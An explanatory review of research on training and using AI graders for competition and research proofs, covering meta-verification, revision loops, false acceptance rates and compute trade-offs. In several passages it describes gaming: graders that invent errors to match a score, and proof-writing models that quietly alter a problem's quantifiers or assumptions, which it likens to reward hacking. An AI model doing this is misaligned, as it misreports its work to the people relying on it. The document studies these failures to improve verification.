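OSVerify filters objections after a grader has made them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, instead trained the grader, a model that also writes proofs, to make fewer bad objections.

They started with 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs for them. Experts scored a sample of these proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The grader then learned by reinforcement learning to write an assessment and predict the score. Apart from a requirement to use the right format, its reward was

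1 − |predicted score − expert score|

This reward doesn't depend on the grader's reasons. If a proof deserves 0, the grader earns full reward for predicting 0, even if it invents an error in a sound step and never notices the real one. Training on scores alone can therefore produce a grader whose scores match the experts' but whose objections don't help anyone repair the proof.

#### Meta-verification

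Shao and colleagues added a second model, the meta-verifier, that reads the grader's assessment and checks whether the reported errors exist and justify the predicted score. Experts had scored a set of assessments on these criteria, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their scores. Shao and colleagues then multiplied the grader's original reward by the meta-verifier's score.

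The table shows how this changes the incentive for a proof that deserves 0. The quality scores in it are hypothetical.

| Grader's assessment | Quality score | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 0 and finds the fatal error | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicts 0 and invents an error | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicts 0.5 and reports a real minor error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predicts 1 and reports no error | any | 0 | 0 |

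The new reward gives a grader nothing for inventing an error to justify the right score, whereas the old one gave more for this than for reporting a real but minor error.

On proofs set aside for validation, meta-verification raised the average quality of the grader's assessments from 0.85 to 0.96 and left the accuracy of its scores unchanged. It would therefore matter most to someone who uses the grader's objections, such as a proof's author, and less to someone who only wants to know which proofs to keep.

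The quality scores came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the training reward, so some of the increase may reflect what that model scores highly rather than what an expert would accept. Expert scores for a fresh sample of assessments would settle this, but Shao and colleagues don't report any.

#### Labels without experts

The second check also allowed Shao and colleagues to label new proofs automatically. The grader assesses each proof several times. Whenever it reports a problem, the meta-verifier reviews that assessment several times, and a majority of those reviews must confirm it. The proof's label then follows from three rules:

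1. If enough of the assessments with the lowest score survive review, the proof gets that score.
2. If no reported problem survives, the proof gets 1.
3. In any other case, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose eight assessments of a proof include one score of 0, two of 0.5 and five of 1, and the lowest score needs two confirmed assessments. If the meta-verifier confirms the problem reported in the assessment that gave 0, the proof goes to an expert or is dropped, because only one assessment supports that score. If it rejects the problems reported in all three assessments that scored below 1, the proof gets 1.

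This resembles pessimistic verification, except that an objection counts only if it passes review. In the last two rounds of training, these rules replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues say that spot checks agreed well with expert judgment but give no figures.

The rules are better at protecting correct proofs from invented errors than at keeping missed errors out of the training set. If the grader overlooks a flaw every time, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next version of the grader earns a reward for overlooking the flaw too. More assessments per proof make this less likely only for errors that the grader sometimes notices.

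#### The contest results

The finished grader then judged the work of a proof-writing model during its training. The model had to follow each proof with an assessment of it. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. A worthless proof could still earn 0.24 if the assessment correctly rated it worthless, but earned nothing if the assessment rated it perfect.

For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and assessed each 64 times. It revised the best proofs using the reported problems for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 assessments. Mathematical experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs.

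| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad | 4 of 6, and part of another | 73.8% |
| 2024 Putnam competition | 11 of 12, and the last with minor errors | 98.3% |

The first two results are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant that year scored 90. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of the solved problems passed all 64 assessments, and that the system usually identified the real faults in the proofs it couldn't complete.

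These results show that a system built around such a grader can find excellent proofs. They don't show how much meta-verification contributed, since Shao and colleagues report neither a comparison without it nor the grader's TPR and TNR. The search also makes so many attempts that it could work well even if the grader rejected many correct proofs, as long as the grader rarely accepted a flawed one.

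The grading rule doesn't let a proof that relies on a result from another paper score 1 unless it also proves that result, so such rejections would be likely outside contests. The rule prevents a model from bluffing with a citation, but most research papers would fail it. The FirstProof-Eval policy is nearly the opposite, since it accepts a coherent sketch. A second check trained on one of these standards would remove the wrong objections when proofs are graded by the other.

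### Training examples move the balance too

Kong and colleagues trained their own grader on expert labels, starting from Intern-S2-Preview-35B. After each change, they measured both error rates on 94 VerifierBench proofs held out from training. The table's d′ values, which measure how well a grader separates correct proofs from flawed ones, are calculated from the published rates.

| Version | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | d′ |
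|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 | 0.7 |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 | 0.8 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 | 1.0 |
| More expert-labeled proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 | 1.0 |
| Added correct proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 | 1.6 |

Rewarding the grader's reasons improved both the TPR and the TNR slightly, whereas Shao and colleagues saw no change in the accuracy of the scores. One difference is that the judge in Kong and colleagues' training could compare the grader's objections with an expert's notes, while DeepSeek's meta-verifier had only the problem, the proof and the assessment. Notes may give the grader a clearer signal about which error it should have found. But with only 94 test proofs, the half-point gain in the TPR is too small to be meaningful, and the five-point gain in the TNR could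 be chance.

The reward in this experiment was also more lenient. A grader that rejected a flawed proof for entirely false reasons still earned half the full reward, whereas one that accepted the proof earned nothing. A grader that found no error in a flawed proof therefore still did better by inventing one than by saying so.

The next two rows show the effect of the training examples. Kong and colleagues had asked experts to label proofs that were hard to judge, and most of these turned out to be flawed. Adding more of these examples made the grader harsher, much as a stricter prompt does. It caught more flawed proofs but accepted only 56.8% of correct ones, and d′ didn't change.

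To restore the balance, the researchers needed correct proofs that were equally hard to judge. They had models repair their own flawed proofs as the experts had suggested, and kept about 1,200 repaired proofs that both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 approved. With these examples, the share of correct proofs accepted rose by almost 25 percentage points, to 81.4%, while the share of flawed proofs caught fell by less than 3 points.

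A more lenient cutoff alone would have let through many more flawed proofs than that. The rise in d′ from 1.0 to 1.6 suggests the grader also became better at telling the two groups apart. A repaired proof may be especially instructive because it differs from the flawed version mainly where the error was. The grader can't judge such a pair by topic, length or style, so it has to look at the step that changed. Kong and colleagues didn't compare repaired proofs with other correct ones, so the improvement could also have come from more examples of both kinds.

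After a final stage of eight pessimistic readings, the grader's Balanced F1 was 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5-xhigh on the same 94 proofs. The grader may have benefited from training on other proofs of problems from the same benchmark and from receiving a reference solution, which Kong and colleagues withhold from models in the main VerifierBench test. Its lead may therefore be smaller on new, unsolved problems.

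## What changes when the grader works alongside a model that writes proofs?

When a grader decides whether a proof-writing model may stop, a false acceptance becomes more serious than a false rejection, because it ends the search with a wrong proof. Rejecting a correct proof wastes effort and can lead the model to introduce an error, but the model can usually revise again. A strict grader is therefore easier to justify inside such a loop than as a one-time judge. A weakness of the loop is that the model revises until the grader accepts the proof, so any remaining errors are ones that this grader tends to miss.

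### The write, check and revise loop

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe an early loop of this kind. A single language model both writes and grades, in six steps:

1. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigor ahead of the final answer and asks for partial results if the model can't finish.
2. It reviews and improves its own draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its 32,768 reasoning tokens in step 1, so step 2 gives it a second allowance.
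3. The grader checks the solution step by step and lists every issue in a bug report.
4. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and deletes issues that aren't real.
5. The writer revises the solution using the report, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The system accepts or rejects the solution.

The grader follows the GIMO prompt, which separates critical errors from justification gaps. Concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D is a critical error. Swapping a limit and an integral without justifying the swap is a justification gap. After a critical error, the grader skips the steps that depend on it but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases in a proof by cases.

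In Naik and colleagues' tests, most models given this prompt rejected many correct proofs. Those tests asked for a single verdict on a fixed proof. When the grader works in a loop with a proof-writing model, a rejection comes with a list of gaps that the proof-writing model can fill, so the same strictness probably does less harm.

Huang and Yang's system accepts a solution only if it passes all five checks, and gives up if critical errors or major gaps persist. They say only that they repeat the loop "a sufficient number of times" before deciding.

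Huang and Yang report complete solutions to five of the six 2025 IMO problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, had the same models write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the best. The chosen solutions scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively. Huang and Yang offer their printed proofs as evidence but do not report an independent grading.

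MathArena also ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students. The model's score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%, which would have moved it from 92nd place to third among 434 contestants. Neither comparison isolates the grader's contribution, because the loop also lets the model work on one solution for much longer.

All three models failed on problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. Gemini's output correctly showed that 4,048 tiles are enough, but its proof that no smaller number works was wrong because it assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares. A tile that spans several rows can be to the left of one row's uncovered square and to the right of another's. Huang and Yang had hoped that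 the system would either solve a problem or report failure, but here it produced a wrong proof.

They report only their impressions of the grader from long use, not error rates. It seldom missed a critical error, and when it did, another run would usually catch it. It also reported gaps that a mathematician wouldn't count as gaps. The prompt encourages the writing model to reword a passage when it disagrees with an objection, as an author might after a referee misreads a paper, so a false rejection may only make a correct proof more explicit.

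### Stopping at the first acceptance

A loop that stops at the first acceptance gives every flawed attempt a chance to end the search. Suppose that a share p of the writer's attempts are correct and that the attempts are independent. The chance that the accepted proof is correct is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR))

The table compares two hypothetical graders when one attempt in 100 is correct.

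| | Lenient grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts accepted (TPR) | 90% | 60% |
| Flawed attempts accepted (1 − TNR) | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that the accepted proof is correct | 8% | 38% |
| Average number of attempts until an acceptance | 9 | 63 |
| Correct proof accepted within 100 attempts | 8% | 30% |
| Wrong proof accepted within 100 attempts | 92% | 50% |
| Nothing accepted within 100 attempts | almost 0% | 20% |

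The strict grader rejects four times as many correct attempts as the lenient one, but its search is far more likely to end with a correct proof. For a given p, the reliability of the accepted proof depends only on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, which is 9 for the lenient grader and 60 for the strict one. False rejections lengthen the search, which matters most when the budget is small or the writer is unlikely to find a correct proof again. With a perfect grader, the search would end with a correct proof within 100 attempts 63% of the time, about twice as often as with the strict one.

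Huang and Yang require a proof to pass five checks. If the checks were independent, the lenient grader would still accept 59% of correct attempts but only one flawed attempt in 100,000, so nearly every accepted proof would be correct. But if 2% of flawed attempts contain an error that this grader never notices, those attempts pass all five checks, and only about 23% of accepted proofs are correct. DeepSeekMath-V2 requires 64 passes, which also can't catch an error that its grader never notices.

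Revision makes such blind spots more important. The writer fixes the errors that the grader reports, but nothing prompts it to fix the others, so the final proof may score much higher with this grader than with a different one.

### How often revision repairs and damages solutions

In Huang and colleagues' tests of pessimistic verification, some revisions made a correct solution wrong. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how often its system did this. The system turns a solution into a list of claims and checks them in order, using software for algebra and exact computation when needed. It stops at the first claim that fails, because later steps may depend on it, and the writing model redoes the solution from that point.

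The list also includes claims about completeness. Suppose a solution finds the roots 2 and −1 of an equation but overlooks −2. Substituting the two roots back into the equation won't reveal the omission, but checking a separate claim that the solution has found every root of x² = 4 will. Graders often miss absent cases, so it helps to make them check completeness explicitly.

Zou and colleagues tested four models on 170 competition problems, which gave 680 initial solutions. Their accuracy figures imply that 287 of these had the right answer and 393 had a wrong one. After up to three rounds, the system had corrected 152 of the wrong answers (39%) and changed five of the right ones to wrong ones (2%). This raised accuracy from 42.2% to 63.8%.

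The net effect of revision depends on how often the writer is right at the start. On the 30 problems that all four models had already solved, revision could only lower accuracy, and it did so slightly. On the 82 problems that at most one model had solved, accuracy rose by 28 percentage points.

The count of five spoiled answers may miss many false rejections, because the checker can object to a correct solution without changing its final answer. Zou and colleagues also scored only final answers, so a solution could keep the right answer while its reasoning got worse. If a claim still fails in the last round, their system returns one more revision without checking it, rather than declining to answer.

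### When the grader shares the writer's blind spots

Making the grader more independent of the writer is one way to avoid blind spots. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) report observations from building an open-source system for research problems, but give no error rates. When the model wrote and checked a proof in the same session, it tended to accept its own argument, errors included. Using the same model in a separate session removed the shared text but not the shared habits of reasoning, and the grader still often missed subtle flaws.

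Their system, also called QED, keeps the writer and the grader in separate sessions. The grader receives the problem and the finished proof but none of the writer's earlier reasoning. An optional mode uses up to three different models as writers and graders, so that one may catch what another misses.

In the reported results, however, GPT-5.5 both wrote and graded the proofs. The grader accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts upheld all 17. Separate sessions of one model can therefore work well, at least when the grader follows a detailed procedure like QED's.

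An and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0 out of 17, but the 17 are the proofs the grader accepted, not the flawed proofs it was given. If they were a random sample of the proofs this grader accepts, up to about 16% of such proofs could be wrong (at 95% confidence). The 17 are probably less informative than a random sample, because QED solved only five of its 18 research projects and several of the proofs may answer the same question. An and colleagues also don't report how many of the 197 rejected candidates were correct.

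QED's procedure begins by comparing the proof's version of the problem with the original, word by word. An and colleagues found that proof-writing models sometimes changed a quantifier, strengthened an assumption or proved only a special case. A proof of the altered problem could still be valid, so a grader that checked only the reasoning would pass it. An and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. More generally, training a proof-writing model against a fallible grader can reward proofs that only look right.

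An and colleagues' system checks the problem statement, citations and overall structure before it checks the proof line by line, because a single grader instructed to check everything missed important faults. In its mode for harder problems, the system also chooses how much to redo after a rejection. It can request a new proof that follows the same plan, change the plan, or start again with a different approach. The researchers added this choice because proof-writing models often abandoned a sound plan when a step was difficult. A false rejection could also cause a model to abandon a sound plan.

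#### Better writers make less visible errors

A stronger writer makes fewer errors, but those errors may be harder for a grader to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade each other's solutions to problems with known answers, including 2,347 problems in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the graders showed the same pattern. Wrong solutions from weak writers often contained contradictions, while those from strong writers tended to build a consistent argument on an early mistake, such as a missed case.

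Those two rates can cancel out much of a writer's improvement. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of correct solutions from either writer, and the weak writer is right 20% of the time and the strong one 40%. Among accepted solutions, the share that are correct rises to 41% for the weak writer but only to 42% for the strong one.

Problem difficulty mainly affected false rejections. Graders often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected correct solutions when their own attempt failed. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections contained an error in the grader's own attempt. A loop between the writer and grader is therefore most likely to send back correct solutions on hard problems, where the writer is also least likely to produce another one.

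Zhou and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, and their main tests used models that are now old. The finding about writers is still plausible for proofs, because in Pandit and colleagues' tests on competition problems, all three graders had the least trouble with errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the writers.

### Separate graders for searching and scoring

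A grader that guided a proof's revisions is poorly suited to judge the final version, because the model has already changed the proof to address that grader's objections. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate graders to guide revisions and to judge the final proof. The benchmark contains 398 theorems from 138 recent papers in theoretical computer science, and models have to prove each theorem without seeing its source paper.

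During the search, an internal grader criticizes the proof and the writer revises it. The grading prompts, adapted partly from QED's, tell the grader to look for false premises, unsupported citations and claims that still need proof. The internal grader's approval doesn't count toward the score. Once the search ends, another step compares any cited results with their original statements. Three fresh runs of GPT-5.5 then read only the problem and the tidied proof, which passes if at least two accept it.

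One of the paper's authors reviewed ten accepted proofs that GPT-5.5 had written with the help of an internal grader and found all ten correct, which shows only that the acceptances weren't mostly mistakes. Even if the ten were a random sample, up to about a quarter of accepted proofs could be wrong. GPT-5.5 was also both the writer and the final judge, so separate runs may have shared some blind spots.

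The benchmark's main score counts a theorem as proved if any of five runs produces an accepted proof. The best result was 25.4%, from a system that plans a proof as a set of smaller claims and revises the plan after criticism. This scoring has the same weakness as stopping at the first acceptance, because each run is another chance for a false acceptance. If the final vote wrongly accepted 2% of failed attempts, independently in each run, the score would count as proved nearly 10% of the theorems that the system never proved.

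### Does checking repay its cost?

Checking a solution uses computation that could instead go into generating more attempts. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, compared the two uses on 100 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test. Their system rewrites a solution into steps, each with a stated justification. Language models judge every step, and another model filters out pedantic objections. After a limited number of repairs, the system either certifies the answer or declines to give one.

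The solver's first answer was right 56.3% of the time. The system certified answers in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of those were right. It used about as many tokens per question as eight plain attempts. When Gupta and colleagues instead ran eight plain attempts per question and kept only the 35 questions with the strongest agreement, 82.9% of the answers were right.

The difference was 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the study doesn't establish that either method is better. Matching only the tokens written also favors the checking system, which reads far more text than the solver. Matching tokens read and written would have allowed 19 attempts for voting. With 30 attempts, voting used 57% more tokens in total than the checking system, answered 41% of the questions, and was right on 92.7% of those it answered.

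Checking helped more when the solver was wrong more often. On the 2025 AIME, a high-school competition, 94.7% of certified answers were right, compared with 48.9% of first answers, but the system certified only 19 answers in 90 attempts. On easier problems, where the solver was right more than 93% of the time, certification raised accuracy by at most 5 percentage points and left 13% to 27% of attempts unanswered.

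In a diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed cases went unanswered because the system couldn't put the solution into the required form, so no judge saw it. Counting these as rejections would make the judges look much stricter than they were.

The system could also overcome an objection by recording an extra assumption, such as a standard choice of units. Answers certified without an extra assumption were right 96.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% for those that needed one. The two groups contain different questions, so the gap doesn't show that the assumptions caused errors, but it is a reason to look more closely at proofs that pass only after a grader supplies a convention.

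A right answer also didn't guarantee sound reasoning. An outside language model rejected the reasoning behind 25 of the 105 certified answers, though those 25 were right. No human checked the model's judgments.

The comparison with voting applies only indirectly to proofs, because voting relies on attempts reaching the same multiple-choice answer, and two proofs of one theorem can be entirely different. Choosing among attempted proofs therefore still requires a grader, though the same computation might be better used to generate more attempts and check each one fewer times.

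Zou and colleagues' results are more favorable to checking. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, their system answered 72.4% of the problems correctly and used about 89,000 tokens per problem. Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own solution without checking each claim, answered 61.8% correctly with about 36,000 tokens per problem. The main comparison allowed both methods up to three rounds of correction but didn't equalize their computation, so better checking may not account for the whole 10.6-point difference.

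### Sorting a hostile grader's objections

Checking can also use up a person's time. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), economist Moran Koren had Claude Opus 4.8 propose results and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, try to refute them. Koren describes the work as a demonstration on one problem, designing incentives that discourage students and instructors from exploiting lenient grading, and warns that the paper's mathematics is unverified.

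Codex flagged standard conventions as errors, criticized proofs for not being more general than they needed to be, and gave too much weight to degenerate cases. Koren's rule was to check the algebra before accepting or dismissing each objection. When Codex found a real error, it usually gave a counterexample or identified a specific step that didn't follow.

Three objections led to corrections. One used an example with two students and two courses to show that a claim about incentives held only on average, not in every outcome. Another showed that the proposed payments couldn't always balance, and the third showed that a complicated construction was unnecessary for its stated purpose. Koren writes that a "substantial fraction" of the objections were false but gives no count, so we can't tell how much checking it took to find each real error.
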